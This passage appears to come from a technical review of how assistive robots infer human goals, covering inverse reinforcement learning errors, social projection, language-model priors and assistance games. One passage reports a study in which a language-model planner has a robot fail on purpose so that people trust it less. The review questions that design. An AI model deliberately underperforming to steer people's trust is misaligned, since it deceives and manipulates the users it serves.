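Suppose β = 1 and someone values the red mug 0.01 more than the blue one. They push towards red 50.25% of the time. If they valued blue 0.01 more, they would push towards red 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the human model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This hardly matters if the person doesn't care which mug they get, but someone with a severe tremor may care a great deal and still push almost equally in both directions.

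The table of rewards A and B shows why the discount rate matters. A robot that assumes a rate of 0.9 has no reason to prefer one reward to the other, but with a rate of 0.88 the two rewards lead to different behaviour. If Φ were much larger than 100, an even smaller difference in the rate would make the behaviour differ.

The result for β fits the example in which the robot estimated a preference of 0.5 instead of 2. The estimate's squared error was 2.25, but its STARC distance was 0 because it still ranked red above blue. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β multiplies the reward by the ratio of the real β to the assumed one, which here is 0.25. However, this assumes that the robot knows the person's policy exactly. After only two pushes, a robot that assumes too high a β can still become 98% sure of the wrong mug.

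Hong and colleagues also considered wrong discount rates and wrong ideas about how the world works. They found that the divergence between the policies is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. Both results are correct, because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues' upper limit | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the behaviour | Exactly one fits best | Several may fit equally well |
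| Measure of error | Distance between reward parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| What the result covers | The average over possible recordings | The worst case over possible rewards |

Which result is more relevant depends on how many rewards the robot considers. A robot that only has to decide between the red and blue mugs, with a fixed reward for each, will never consider reward B, but a method that can learn any reward function might. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the set must still contain the true one.

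A robot that stays confident while the person keeps correcting it may have a wrong model of that person. Another sign is that more data stops helping, as happened in the Berkeley comparison when the driver planned only one step ahead.

### The tilted cup

An IRL method compares what the person did with the alternatives they had, which researchers call the person's *choice set*. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that they always spill at least three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

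Suppose the robot considers two equally likely rewards, one that favours keeping the coffee in the cup and one that favours spilling it. The difference between spilling nothing and spilling everything is worth 4 units, and β = 1. The person spills 75% of the coffee. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to the person having wanted the cup upright.

| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | After 1 demonstration | After 3 demonstrations |
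|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 75% or 100% | 0.73 | 0.95 |

If the robot assumes the wrong choice set, more demonstrations make it more confident in a wrong conclusion about what the user wants. The sign of this failure is that the robot copies the user's mistakes.

Users are unlikely to show the robot their limits, because they are trying to do the task well. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that if a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β = 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

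One proposal is to compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler motions that the person could probably have made. The robot generates these by adding small random errors to the demonstrated path, by looking for a similar path that needs fewer joystick inputs, and by looking for one in which the inputs change less. Most of these alternatives spill even more coffee than the demonstration, so the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

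This approach may underestimate what the user can do. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that underestimating is safer for people who always choose their best available option. In the worst case, a robot that underestimates its user learns nothing, but one that overestimates its user becomes certain of the wrong reward.

Ten students with an average age of 22 tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints and a two-axis joystick. The researchers made each task difficult in a different way:

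- Participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but couldn't rotate the gripper.
- They had to stack a marker while the software added random movements.
- They had to carry coffee while every movement across the table also tilted the cup.

After three to five demonstrations of each task, the robot inferred the reward more accurately with the new method than with Bayesian IRL, and its movements were closer to what participants had wanted. A version that used only random errors as alternatives did less well, so the simpler motions were important. Participants also rated the new method significantly higher. The study shows that a robot can learn to do better than its teacher, but the researchers imposed the same limitations on everyone, while real impairments vary. The method also has settings that may need adjusting for each environment.

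*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the problem more generally. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that thinks they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, much as it would misread someone who hadn't seen the blue mug.

Freedman and colleagues found that some of a robot's errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. This happens if the person would make the same choice from their real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and the robot is as likely to include too many options as too few. The most harmful errors occurred when the best option was unavailable to the person, and the real and assumed sets each contained options missing from the other. In the extreme case, the person's choice is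 the worst option in the assumed set under their true reward, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

Their simulations also suggest that underestimating people doesn't always make a robot cautious. Robots that left out some of the person's options, but not the best one, tended to be overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey found the reverse in their own simulations, so the effect probably depends on which options are missing.

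The robot may also lack information that the person had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a good decision can look like a mistake if the recordings omit something the person observed, as often happens in healthcare. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. For example, if someone steers the arm around a part of the table that looks empty, a small change such as adding a puddle there would explain the detour. The designer can then check whether the camera could have missed a puddle.

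### People who are trying to teach

People who know that a robot is learning may change their behaviour to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares robots designed to account for this with robots that aren't. It calls a person *literal* if they simply do the task and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that will be informative to the robot.

Suppose a robot is learning whether it may carry drinks across a rug, and the routes over and around the rug are equally long. A literal person who doesn't mind would take each route half the time. A pedagogic person who doesn't mind would always cross the rug, to show that it is allowed. The robot sees the person go around. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes literal behaviour assigns a probability of 0.67 that the rug is off limits. A robot that assumes teaching assigns a probability of 1, because a teacher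 would have crossed the rug if that were allowed.

Milli and Dragan proved that one of these mistakes is never worse than the other. Write H₀ and H₁ for a literal and a pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for robots that expect each of them, and U for how well the pair does:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching is assumed to improve on literal behaviour when the robot is literal. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. Taking a teacher literally is therefore at least as good as mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

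They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score points. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score.

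As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with literal participants. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model fit only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with the same mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

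A model that predicted people's actions better did not change the pedagogic robot's accuracy. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that better predictions can even make inferences worse. The example has two possible goals and nine observed actions, three from people with the first goal and six from people with the second. One model assigns these actions four times the probability that the other does, but assigns a lower probability to the true goals (0.125 instead of 0.148). Both models start by treating the goals as equally likely, although the second goal is twice as common in the data, and the model that predicts actions less well happens to compensate for this.

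It therefore seems safer for an assistive robot to start by taking people literally. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could also make robots easier to teach, and that a simpler robot might be better if people can understand how it learns.

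## How projection misreads people

A method based on social projection takes its assumptions about people from the robot, so its mistakes tend to overstate how similar people are to the robot. Psychologists have measured the same tendency in how people judge each other.

### People who expect others to agree

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to imagine that a film crew had recorded them praising a supermarket and wanted to use the recording in a television advertisement. Students who said they would sign a release allowing this estimated that 75.6% of their peers would sign too. Students who said they would refuse estimated that 57.3% would sign. 66% of the group said they would sign, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low.

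The effect also appeared when students faced a real choice. The researchers asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought 62.2% of students would agree, while the 32 who refused thought 33.0% would.

Students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore the board than about someone who didn't. They seemed to think their own choice needed less explaining. MIRROR has a similar limitation, because its implants change only when the person does something the robot wouldn't. Suppose the robot prefers blue, and the person pushes towards the blue mug because pushing the other way hurts. The robot's own policy already predicts that push, so the robot learns nothing about the pain.

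People correct for differences between themselves and others, but often too little. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) gave students two cups of cola and told them which was Coke and which was Pepsi. The students then estimated what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without being told. Their average estimate was 64.8%, while the true figure was 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers offered a $50 prize for the best estimate, the average fell to 54.4%.

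In another experiment, students read that Tom had loved or hated a comedian's show, then heard him recommend it in an ambiguous phone message. They had to say whether a friend who didn't know Tom's opinion would think he was being sarcastic. When students had three seconds to answer, 66% of answers were "yes" if Tom had hated the show and 28% if he had loved it. With no time limit, the figures were 50% and 45%, so the bias almost disappeared.

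Epley and colleagues conclude that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps, stopping at the first estimate that seems plausible. Fitting an implant can go wrong in the same way. If the designer allows only a few fitting steps, or sets a strong prior that the human and the robot don't differ, the human model will stay close to the robot even when the recordings support a larger change.

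### When oneself is a fair sample

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of this "false" consensus is sound reasoning. A student who knows nothing about how other students feel about sandwich boards still has one piece of evidence, their own feeling, and would be wrong to ignore it.

Suppose the student starts by treating every possible level of agreement, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

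estimated share = (number who agreed + 1) / (number observed + 2)

A student who agrees and has no other evidence should estimate that 2/3 of students would agree, and one who refuses should estimate 1/3, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap in the sandwich-board experiment was 29 points, so on average the students gave their own choice no more weight than this calculation justifies. The two groups gave different estimates of the same number, so they couldn't both be right, but each student may still have reasoned well from what they knew.

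The argument for projection weakens as other evidence comes in. If a student has watched 17 others decide, their own choice should move the estimate by only 5 percentage points, because the denominator is 20 once they count themselves. Similarly, a robot's default handover speed becomes less useful as the robot gathers more observations of the user.

Dawes's argument also requires the observer to come from the population they are judging, as a student does when judging other students. A robot is not a sample of the people it serves. If it prefers blue mugs, that is because a designer gave it a reward function that favours blue. The preference is informative if the designer first asked the household what they liked, but then the evidence comes from the household. If the designer guessed, the preference is only as informative as that guess, however many robots share it.

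### Language models with a stake of their own

Projection is hard to tell from inference in a single answer, because a robot that assumes everyone likes blue will be right about everyone who does. In *Mind or Message?* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues separated the two in an audit of language models.

Models from two families negotiated with each other 160 times over job offers and supply contracts. Each deal covered five issues, and each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. The researchers then showed the unaltered transcripts to a model acting as an outside reader, which had its own private payoffs. The reader had to say which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators.

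The reader named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its payoffs matched that negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when its payoffs were the inverse. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

This comparison isolates projection because the reader received the same words and offers in both conditions. Only its own payoffs changed, and those contain no information about what the negotiator wants, so a reader that relied on the transcript alone would have given the same answers both times. Using an outside reader was also important because changing a negotiator's own payoffs after the fact would have made its earlier offers stop making sense, and the model might have reacted to that.

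Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it. Matching payoffs also didn't help the reader spot the issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, which it found 34.1% of the time with matching payoffs and 35.3% with inverted ones.

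The 66.6% accuracy is a misleading measure of how well the model understands others. A model that ignored the transcript and always named its own top priority as its partner's would score 100% with matching payoffs and 0% with inverted ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners with similar and opposed preferences. Similarly, testing a robot that prefers blue only in a household that prefers blue can't show whether it infers people's preferences or projects its own.

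These agents had no camera or body, and nobody had designed them to use a self-model. A single model answered all the questions about the transcripts, so other models may project more or less. But the result suggests that a robot could project without its designer intending it, for example if it uses a language model to interpret what its user wants.

### Partners trained with copies of themselves

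Projection can also affect how a robot acts alongside someone. An agent that learns a cooperative task through *self-play*, practising with copies of itself, comes to rely on its partner doing what it would do.

Misjudging another agent matters less in competition than in cooperation. Carroll et al. give an example in which an agent expects its opponent to play well and prepares for a score of 3, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative version, the agent counts on its partner to help it reach a score of 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1. Assistance is cooperative, so a robot that overestimates its similarity to the user can leave the user worse off than a more cautious robot would.

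In the Overcooked experiment, two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of agent. The first had trained by self-play, the second with a small population of other agents, and the third with a model of human players. The researchers built that model by behavioural cloning from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

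The agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds of agent in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the better of those in the remaining two. The overall difference was significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). That analysis left out 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

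In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent waited for soup by one pot while the person was filling the other. People learned to work around some of these habits, which made the agents look better than they were. A user with limited movement may be less able to step aside.

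Carroll et al. suspected that self-play might work better if agents trained in many different kitchens, and later research supports this. Researchers also varied the agents' partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several ways of dividing the work. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score significantly higher than an expert human partner.

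Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and kept early, middle and late versions of each to represent different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them while predicting what would happen next. In two kitchens the agent had never seen, 73 people scored significantly higher with it than with any of five other agents, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a weak partner, it put its onion wherever that would complete at least one soup.

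None of this training used recordings of people, so self-play's problems with human partners don't prove that an agent needs human data. Practising with partners who differ in the right ways may be enough. But the human study didn't include an agent trained on human data, which might have done better. The practice partners also differed only in habits and skill. They could all see the whole kitchen and press every key equally easily, so a robot that has practised only with them has no experience with someone who has a tremor.

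### What a robot's body leaves out

Van Boven and colleagues describe two steps in how people predict each other's emotional reactions. People first estimate how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for how the other person differs from them. A robot can take the first step when a cereal box blocks someone's view of a mug, because it can work out what it would see from that person's position. But it can't estimate how it would react to a sore wrist, because it never felt pain while practicing.

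A restricted field of view is easier to handle than tremor, fatigue or pain. A perceptual implant can restrict the robot's view too, by removing part of what it sees.

In the driving study, Chen and colleagues represented the robot's actions as a bell curve. The policy implant could shift the centre of the curve but not make it wider. Suppose the robot's steering has a standard deviation of 1 degree around its target, while a driver with a tremor has the same target but a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Under the copied policy, a 4-degree swing is about 3,000 times less likely than no swing. Training will therefore push the implant to link such swings to something in the scene, and it may end up predicting that the driver swerves whenever a lorry is nearby. An implant that adds random noise, which Chen and colleagues mention as a simple option, would fit this driver better.

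Fatigue depends on what the person has already done, but a policy implant can respond only to what the latent state records. If tiredness never affected the robot's practice, nothing trained that state to track how long someone has been steering. Suppose a user reaches for the farther blue mug 90% of the time at the start of a session and 30% of the time at the end, while the table looks the same throughout. Given equal data from both periods, the implant will learn a rate of about 60%, which is wrong for both. The driving study wouldn't have revealed this problem, because participants could rest after every six rounds to avoid fatigue.

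Pain changes which actions are worth taking. Suppose pushing the joystick to the right hurts a person's wrist, and the blue mug is on the right, so the person takes the red mug on the left. A perceptual implant can explain this choice by hiding the blue mug, and a policy implant can explain it by making the person head for red, but neither explanation includes the pain. If someone swaps the mugs, the person will take the blue one, but a robot that has learned "heads for red" will predict a painful push to the right. IRL could represent the pain as a penalty on rightward pushes, but only if the designer had included that feature.

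Chen and colleagues say that a self-model learned through reinforcement learning also can't capture people's trust in the robot, their emotions or social norms at first.

### When the right implant is missing

If no implant can represent the real difference, the fitting procedure still returns the best one available. Suppose a user with an unsteady hand sees both mugs and wants the blue one, but pushes the wrong way 38% of the time. The robot has only a perceptual implant, which sets the probability v that the user notices the blue mug before each push. The robot's own policy pushes towards red with probability 0.12 when both mugs are in view and 0.88 when only the red one is. The best fit solves

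0.12 · v + 0.88 · (1 − v) = 0.38

which gives v = 0.66. The implant has turned a tremor into poor attention. It predicts the overall share of pushes perfectly, so a developer who checks only that number will see nothing wrong. But the robot will keep pointing out a mug that the user is already trying to reach.

Adding a policy implant makes it possible to represent the unsteady hand, but creates a different problem. Suppose another user pushes towards red 70% of the time while the cereal box is in the way. Each row of this table fits that behaviour equally well:

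| Chance that the user notices the blue mug | Chance of a push towards red once they notice it | Predicted pushes towards red now | Predicted pushes towards red if the robot outlines the blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.12 | 70% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 70% | 52% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |

In the top row, the perceptual implant alone explains the user's choices. The user wants the blue mug as much as the robot does but usually fails to see it. In the bottom row, the policy implant alone explains them, because the user sees the blue mug every time but usually goes for the red one. The middle row combines the two explanations. More recordings of the user at the same table would measure the 70% more precisely but would not help determine which row is right.

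Chen and colleagues expect this ambiguity and compare it to the one in IRL. They suggest keeping a probability distribution over the implant settings instead of a single best setting. Otherwise, the choice between the rows depends on the designer's prior and on details of the fitting. The comparison between the two implants may also be uneven, since a neural network can fit many more patterns, including accidental ones, than a few viewing distances can.

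### Signs of failure that a developer can measure

The most direct check is to compare what people do after a message with what the human model predicted. For the unsteady user, the model predicts that outlining the blue mug will cut pushes towards red from 38% to 12%. If they stay at 38%, the user had probably already seen the mug. Gurney and Marsella propose that when an explanation of someone's behaviour fails, the observer should give less weight to the assumptions behind it next time. A robot could apply this by becoming less likely to blame the user's eyesight.

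A developer can also repeat the language model audit on a robot by training one self-model that prefers blue and another that prefers red, then fitting implants to both using the same recordings of the same user. If the two human models predict different behavior from the user in a new situation, the difference comes from the robot.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
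| Behaviour before and after a message | It changes much less than predicted | The model has mistaken a difference in action for one in perception |
| Human models built from self-models with opposite preferences | They make different predictions about the same user | The robot is projecting its own reward |
| Accuracy for users who share the robot's preferences and users who don't | It is much higher for the first group | Projection is passing for inference |
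| Implants fitted several times from different starting values | They fit equally well but have different settings | The recordings can't separate perception from policy |
| Implants fitted to the start and end of each session | They differ in the same way every time | Fatigue, or the user is learning |
| Collisions, and time spent waiting for the user | They stay high although the robot does well with copies of itself | The robot relies on the user to act as it would |

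The robot's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. In the negotiation audit, the model that answered the questions reported an average confidence of 0.537 when it had identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when it hadn't.

The choice of test users also matters. The young university volunteers who drove with MIRROR probably included few people with a tremor or a painful wrist. A robot tested on such a group could pass every check in the table and still have no implant for the people it is meant to assist.

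## Combining the two, and acting while unsure

Social projection gives a robot a detailed first guess about a person, and IRL can correct that guess using what the person does. A robot could combine them by starting from its own model of the task and being ready to revise any part of it, including what the person sees, believes and wants. It would still often be unsure, so it also needs a way to help before it has worked out what the person wants.

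### A combined procedure

The procedure would have four steps:

1. The robot practises the task with many different goals. This gives it a world model and a policy that accepts a goal as an input.
2. It sets a prior over the ways the person might differ from it. Its own perception and reward are the starting guess, but other settings also get some probability.
3. It watches the person and raises the probability of the settings under which its own policy would have acted as they did.
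4. It relies less on the prior as observations accumulate, and less on the whole model if its predictions keep failing.

The third step uses the following update:

P(v, θ, β | actions) ∝ P(v, θ, β) · Π_t π(a_t | b_t(v), θ, β)

Here v is what the person can see, and b_t(v) is the belief the robot would form from that view. θ is the person's reward function, β is how reliably they act on it, and π is the robot's policy. The prior over θ should be wide, because a robot's reward function is weak evidence of what its user likes.

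Most of the parts already exist, but combining them in one assistive robot is still only a proposal. MIRROR models a person's perception by adjusting a copy of the robot's own model, LEAPT infers beliefs from the person's viewpoint, and the coin-collecting agents infer each other's goals by running their own policies.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tested another part, starting from a skilled agent and adjusting it with human data. They trained an agent by self-play in many Overcooked kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for a model of human players. They point out that a network with random starting weights also has a prior, namely that people act at random, and most people are better than that. In tests with simulated players, models that started from the skilled agent needed far less human data and worked in new kitchens. However, they fitted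 these models by behavioural cloning, so the models predict actions without representing goals or beliefs.

The doctoral proposal at the CMU Robotics Institute approaches the same idea from IRL. Its algorithm, TILR, is designed to start with a good guess about an unknown partner and adapt quickly to each person. It was tested on a simulated household task, rearranging objects on a surface.

### Noticing that the model has failed

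More data automatically reduces the prior's influence, as in the weighted estimate of handover speed. But if none of the robot's hypotheses is true, it needs a way to detect that. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses β for this, treating it as a measure of how well the model is currently working rather than how rational the person is. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) updates the probabilities of β and the person's goal together, and lets both change over time.

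Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the two mugs. It gives a probability of 0.9 to β = 1 and 0.1 to β = 0, which would mean its model is useless. But the person wants a teaspoon between the mugs, and makes four pushes towards each side. These pushes lower the probability that β = 1 to 0.22. If the next push is towards the red mug, the probability that the person wants that mug rises only to 0.58, compared with 0.88 for a robot that kept β fixed at 1.

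This check catches only behaviour that fits none of the goals the robot is considering. Someone who pushes steadily towards the red mug because they can't see the blue one is easy to predict, so β stays high even though the robot is wrong about what they want.

### Language models as a source of the prior

Practice doesn't teach a robot how often people want blue mugs, or whether they trust a robot with a knife. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they might supply a prior for such things. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Bowen Zhang and Harold Soh described situations to two language models and asked how people would respond. Neither model received any training examples for these tasks. The table compares the language models' errors with those of models built for each task.

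| What the model had to predict | GPT-3.5 variant | FLAN-T5 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How appropriate people find a household robot's action, on a five-point scale | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| How much people trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| Answers to questions about social situations (share wrong) | 27.8% | 18.1% | 34.0% |

These are good results for models with no task-specific training, but both models were poor at judging space. Zhang and Soh found 56 scenes in which the GPT-3.5 variant had called it appropriate for a robot to vacuum or mop clearly within someone's personal space. When they asked directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, both models got all 56 wrong. Asking the GPT-3.5 variant to reason step by step raised its score to 15 out of 56. In one of its wrong answers, it concluded that a robot cleaning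 an area of 2 metres would not intrude on a person 0.53 metres away. Both models date from 2022, and newer ones may do better.

It also matters whose habits the prior reflects. In the household scenes, the correct answers came from 15 people who looked at a picture of each scene but weren't in it. The models' own knowledge comes from their training text, and people who steer a robot arm by sipping and puffing are surely a tiny share of its writers.

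The GPT-3.5 variant also underestimated how much people disagree. Its answers had only 47% to 59% of the entropy of people's ratings, depending on the kind of scene. This is a problem for anyone with unusual preferences. Suppose 10% of people prefer red mugs, but the language model's estimate is 1%. A user with β = 0.25 who prefers red would have to push towards the red mug ten times, instead of five, before the robot considered red more likely than blue.

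Zhang and Soh also used the GPT-3.5 variant to plan a robot's actions. They showed 65 people videos of a robot arm passing dirty utensils, and at each turn participants could let the robot pass the next one or fetch it themselves. The robot could handle a spatula, a whisk and scissors, but always dropped the knife. The language model predicted that people would trust the robot too much after several successes, so the robot deliberately handed over the scissors the wrong way round. Only 9 of 32 people then let it pass the knife, compared with 21 of the 33 who saw a robot that never failed on purpose.

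An assistive robot should probably just tell the user that it can't handle knives. The model also made a wrong prediction about five people in the study. They chose to fetch the whisk themselves, so the planner predicted that they wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either. They did trust it, because the knife's handle looked more like the spatula's.

Newer systems such as AutoToM, MindPower and MindHelper try to infer from language and video what a particular person wants, but MindHelper scored low in simulated homes, which suggests that such inferences are still unreliable. A language model may also project its own stake onto others, as in the negotiation audit.

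It is also unclear how well language models predict people's reactions to a robot's actions. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) examined 113 works on predicting other agents, looking for experiments that chose an action, predicted a real person's response to it and checked the prediction. None of the 25 language-model works contained such an experiment, but two other works did. One of them, a 2020 study by Soh and colleagues of how watching a robot succeed or fail changes people's trust in it, also supplied some of the data for Zhang and Soh's trust test.

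Recordings are a weak substitute for such experiments. A carer may point out the blue mug mostly when the person is already looking for it. A model trained on recordings of these moments would learn that people reach for the blue mug after someone points to it, even if pointing makes no difference. Jiang and Wang propose choosing between two messages at random and recording the prediction for each in advance. A robot could do this by choosing at random whether to outline the blue mug or stay silent.

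### Help that suits several goals

A robot can often help without knowing the goal. Javdani and colleagues have the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the current situation, and u is the person's command. Q_g is the cost of taking action a and then finishing the task as well as possible.

Suppose the gripper is 40 cm from each mug and the mugs are 40 cm apart. The robot can move the gripper 10 cm and tries to minimize the distance left to go.

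| Movement | Left to red | Left to blue | Average at even odds | Average if red is 0.88 likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| Forward, between the mugs | 31.7 cm | 31.7 cm | 31.7 cm | 31.7 cm |
| Straight towards red | 30 cm | 36 cm | 33 cm | 30.7 cm |

When the person is equally likely to want either mug, the robot should move forward between the two. It should turn towards the red mug once the probability that the person wants it passes about 0.71. Waiting is the worst option in both cases. But if the gripper were already directly between the mugs, no movement would bring it closer to both.

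The robot must infer the goal only from the person's commands, not from the arm's path. Otherwise it could move the arm towards red, count that movement as evidence for red, and become more confident in its own guess.

Javdani and colleagues compared this method with one that waits until it is confident about a single goal and then blends its commands with the user's. In the feeding experiment, 22 people without motor impairments speared food with a fork on a robot arm. They finished faster with the new method, succeeded more often and ranked it higher. Eight of them never had to switch control modes. The early help was especially useful because the hardest part, turning the fork to face downwards, came first.

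But people felt less in control the more the robot helped. In a simpler grasping task with ten people, the new method was again faster, but participants tended to prefer blending. One disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding experiment, the robot sometimes pulled the fork back to a slightly wrong position while the user was trying to correct it. Full autonomy was the fastest method there, but it chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

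### Assistance games

Javdani's method assumes that people act as if the robot weren't helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the robot as players in a cooperative game, now often called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which determines what is rewarding. Only the person knows θ, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person to teach it.

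In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items in total, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ = 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From that, a robot that started with no idea of θ would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the best choice for a person working alone is not always the best way to show a robot what they want.

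Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, not on the full history. This makes the game much easier to solve, though still hard.

Assistance games work best when people teach. In a simulated cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a perfectly rational teacher and a robot that expected one always made the right recipe. When the simulated person made random errors and didn't teach, the same robot succeeded 36% of the time, and a robot with the correct model of that person succeeded 48%. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that expecting a teacher is risky. An unsteady joystick user is more like the simulated person who made errors and didn't teach.

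For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a Minecraft game in which the user can see a blueprint of a house but the assistant can't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the user will do next. A search then uses these predictions to evaluate possible actions.

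Separating prediction from action was important. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn both at once, mostly learned that placing blocks tended to be a mistake, so it built almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which separates the two, built 27% of the house with a simulated user and cut the user's building actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared human models using 18 recorded games from five people. Prediction error here is cross-entropy on the actions real people took when playing alone, so lower is better.

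| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained to build houses itself (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Cloning combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The model in the first row resembles social projection without correction, and it is far too fast and predicts poorly. The cloned model predicts single actions well but falls behind as its errors add up. Combining the two gave the most realistic builder and the best assistants, which supports the idea of starting with a capable planner and fitting it to people.

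In the human study, 16 people built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a user broke one wrongly placed block, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones. However, mistakes in Minecraft are easy to undo, while some mistakes by a robot arm, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone.

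### When to ask

Javdani's method never asks questions, because its formula assumes that the goal will become clear right after the next action. It also avoids steering the arm somewhere just to learn more. Javdani and colleagues defend this by pointing out that users keep providing information anyway and that frequent questions frustrate them. Still, an occasional question can be worthwhile. A simple rule is to ask when

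(1 − p) · L > c

where p is the probability of the most likely goal, L is the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c is the cost of asking. If the wrong mug costs 10 and a question costs 2, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.8.

The robot may also be able to wait for another push. Suppose it starts at even odds, both mugs are in view, and each push costs the user 0.5. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

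| Option | Steady user (β = 1) | Unsteady user (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a mug now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Wait for one push, then fetch | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Ask, then fetch | 2.0 | 2.0 |

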